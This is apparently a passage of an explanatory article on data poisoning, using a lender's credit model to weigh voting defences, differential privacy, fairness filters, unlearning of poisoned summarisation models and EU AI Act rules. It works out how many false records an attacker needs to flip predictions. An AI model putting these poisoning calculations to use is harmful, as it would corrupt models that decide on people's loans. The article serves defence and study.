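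*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the voting method's guarantees by letting the models' training sets overlap in a controlled way. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) applies voting to networks of linked records, where an attacker may add or remove links. If a conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is correct, voting with the most data-efficient models tolerates as much poison as any defence can, up to a constant factor.

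### Differential privacy

To limit the effect of any one record through differential privacy, the lender can add random noise to its counts. Suppose it calculates each region's lead, meaning its defaults minus its repayments, then adds the noise and predicts "defaulted" if the result is above zero. Adding or removing a record changes the lead by one. To satisfy the definition of differential privacy, the lender can draw the noise from a Laplace distribution, a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak, with a scale of 1/ε. If ε is 0.1, the average size of the noise is 10, and the chance that it reverses a lead of m is

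½ × e^(−m/10)

In the region with 600 defaults and 400 repayments, the lead is 200 and the chance is about one in a billion.

The noise protects borrowers from the fraudster who balanced the totals to find out whether one repaid loan was in the file. The model now predicts "repaid" with a probability of about 55% if the loan is in the file and 50% if it isn't, so the fraudster learns very little from the prediction. Querying the model again doesn't help, because the lender draws the noise only once, during training.

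The protection against poisoning weakens as false records accumulate. Each invented repayment multiplies the chance of a wrong prediction by about 1.1 until the lead disappears. The chance is about 1 in 44,000 after 100 invented repayments, 18% after 190, and more than half after 201. The noise can also cause wrong predictions when there is no attack. A small group with a genuine lead of ten has an 18% chance of getting the wrong prediction.

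In general, the limit weakens in the same way, from e^ε for one record to e^(kε) for k records, a property that *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020) calls group privacy. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (2019) used this property to derive a limit on attackers. It measures an attack with a cost function, whose value is lower the closer the model comes to what the attacker wants. To reduce that value by a factor of τ, the attacker has to change at least (ln τ)/ε records. A hundredfold reduction takes at least 47 records when ε is 0.1 and at least five when ε is 1.

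To train a neural network with differential privacy, developers usually cap each example's influence on a training step and add noise to the total. This can make the model much less accurate. *Witches' Brew* (2020) found that using this method to hold a poisoning attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 below 15% lowered accuracy by more than 20%.

*Amulet* (2025), which presents software for testing how defences interact, reports that private training protects less as the number of poisoned records grows. With 67 poisoned records, private training cut an attack's success rate from 98.9% to 2.0% at ε = 1 and to 3.6% at ε = 8. With 673, the attack succeeded about half the time at either setting. With 3,367, private training gave no protection. The results for 67 records are much better than the general bound guarantees, since an ε of 8 allows even one record to multiply a probability by almost 3,000.

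A backdoor attacker can change both the training data and a later input, but the voting guarantee covers only changes to the training data. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) extends the guarantees to both by also adding noise to the input when the model makes a prediction. It shows how to combine this with either voting or private training, and tests the method on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The guarantees cover only a limited number of training changes and a small change to the input. With private training, the defender must also train many models to calculate the guarantees.

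None of this protects the stored file. A thief who copies it can read the original records, however much noise the lender adds during training.

### When remedies conflict

A filter that removes unusual records can remove a small group's genuine ones. Suppose a region has 950 older borrowers, of whom 900 defaulted, and 50 younger borrowers, of whom 40 repaid. A crude filter compares each record with the region as a whole and deletes all 90 repayments as likely errors. The only younger borrowers left are the ten who defaulted. A model that treats the age groups separately will then refuse all younger applicants, although 80% of them would have repaid.

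If the lender compared younger borrowers only with one another, the filter would keep the 40 repayments. But small groups are easier to poison as well as easier to delete by accident. After this change, a fraudster would need to add only 31 false defaults for defaults to outnumber repayments among younger borrowers, whereas reversing the prediction for older borrowers would take 851 false repayments.

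A filter can cause this harm even if its average rate of mistaken removals is low. If it discarded 5.4% of 10,000 clean records, the 540 lost records could include every member of a group of 300. Li and colleagues acknowledge that rare but genuine examples can get extreme scores, which is why their filter looks for agreement between rankings.

Weighting has the opposite problem, because it gives false records in a small group more influence. Suppose two groups are equally common in the population, but the lender has 8,000 records from one and 2,000 from the other. It weights the records so that each group counts for half. A fraudster then adds 200 false records to the smaller group. These are only 2.0% of all the records, but they are 9.1% of the smaller group's. Because that group counts for half, they make up 4.5% of the weighted total. In the larger group, they would have made up only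 1.2%.

The lender could cap the weights, but that would bring back some of the bias. If each record from the smaller group counted only twice as much as one from the larger group, instead of about four times, the false records' share would fall from 4.5% to 3.2%. But leaving aside the false records, the smaller group would make up only a third of the weighted total. If 90% of the larger group and 30% of the smaller group repaid, the estimated repayment rate would be 70% instead of the true 60%.

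In *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, Konstantinov and Lampert (2022) proved that an adversary can sometimes force any learning algorithm to produce an unfair model, whatever weights or filters it uses and however much data it has. This can happen without reducing the model's overall accuracy, and the unfairness can be greater when a protected group makes up a smaller part of the data. For example, an adversary who can corrupt 2% of a file could corrupt 10% of the records of a group that makes up 20% of it, but 50% of the records of a group that makes up 4%. They also analysed two algorithms whose guarantees are within a constant factor of the best possible when there is plenty of data.

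Measures that protect privacy can make poisoning harder to detect. If the lender masks names and addresses, its analysts can't check whether a borrower exists. In federated learning, branches would keep their records and share only model updates, so head office couldn't inspect individual loans. Old copies of the file can help the lender find and undo poisoning, but each one is another copy that a thief could steal.

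### Repairing the damage

After a theft, the lender should cut off the thief's access, replace exposed passwords and keys, and notify the authorities and borrowers where the law requires it. After a leak, it should first close public access, then replace exposed passwords and keys and give any legally required notice. It can't make copied data secret again. Retraining the model wouldn't help unless outsiders could also have changed the file.

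After poisoning, the lender has to stop the attacker from adding more data, restore or correct the file, and replace the models that learned from the false records. It may be able to use an older model in the meantime. If it uses voting and knows which records are false, it only has to retrain the models trained on the parts of the data that contain them. Five false records would affect at most five of the 100 models, but 201 scattered at random would affect about 87, so the lender would still have to retrain most of them.

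A developer may be able to repair a poisoned model without retraining it from the beginning. Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, repaired models that summarise text. They estimated which training examples had affected each model most and checked those examples for signs of poison, such as a negative summary of a positive document. They then reversed the usual direction of training, adjusting the model to fit the suspicious examples less well. On average, this restored 85.3% of the models' original behaviour and used between a sixth and a quarter of the resources needed for full retraining. Against attackers who adapted to the defence, it restored 78% to 82%. Because some of the poison's effect may remain, full retraining on verified data is safer when the developer has the resources for it.

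Restoring an old copy doesn't correct sampling bias if that copy has the same gap. The lender has to collect the missing records or reweight those it has, then retrain the model. Its own decisions may have widened the gap, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. To find out, it may have to lend to a small random sample of applicants the model would reject, and accept some losses.

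Poisoning can leave the same kind of gap. If false defaults led the lender to refuse all younger applicants for a year, deleting those defaults would correct the old records, but the lender would still have no records of loans made to younger borrowers that year. It would have to repair the poisoning first and then the sampling bias it caused.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act deals with biased data and data poisoning in separate articles. Both articles apply to high-risk systems, which include those that assess whether individuals are creditworthy, so the Act would cover the lender's model.

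Article 10, on data governance, requires training data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. Developers must also consider where the data came from, look for gaps, and check for biases that could harm people or lead to unlawful discrimination. The article emphasises systems whose outputs influence their future inputs, as the lender's refusals do.

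Article 15(5), on cybersecurity, requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, evasion and attacks on confidentiality.

Article 10 therefore applies to bad data whatever the cause, while Article 15(5) applies to attacks. The missing ledgers fall under Article 10 alone. The fraudster's 201 invented loans fall under both, because they are errors in the data as well as an attack. When the bribed clerk throws away genuine defaults, the resulting file is unrepresentative, so Article 10 applies. It is less clear whether Article 15(5) does too, because an employee with permission to handle the records may not be an "unauthorised third party". However, the article's list of attacks includes manipulation of training data without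 specifying who carries it out.

Neither article applies to the lender yet. The rules for systems like its credit model were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which is separate from the GDPR changes still under negotiation. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, in The National Law Review (July 2026), gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The lender would have to comply from the earlier date, because the later one is for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices.
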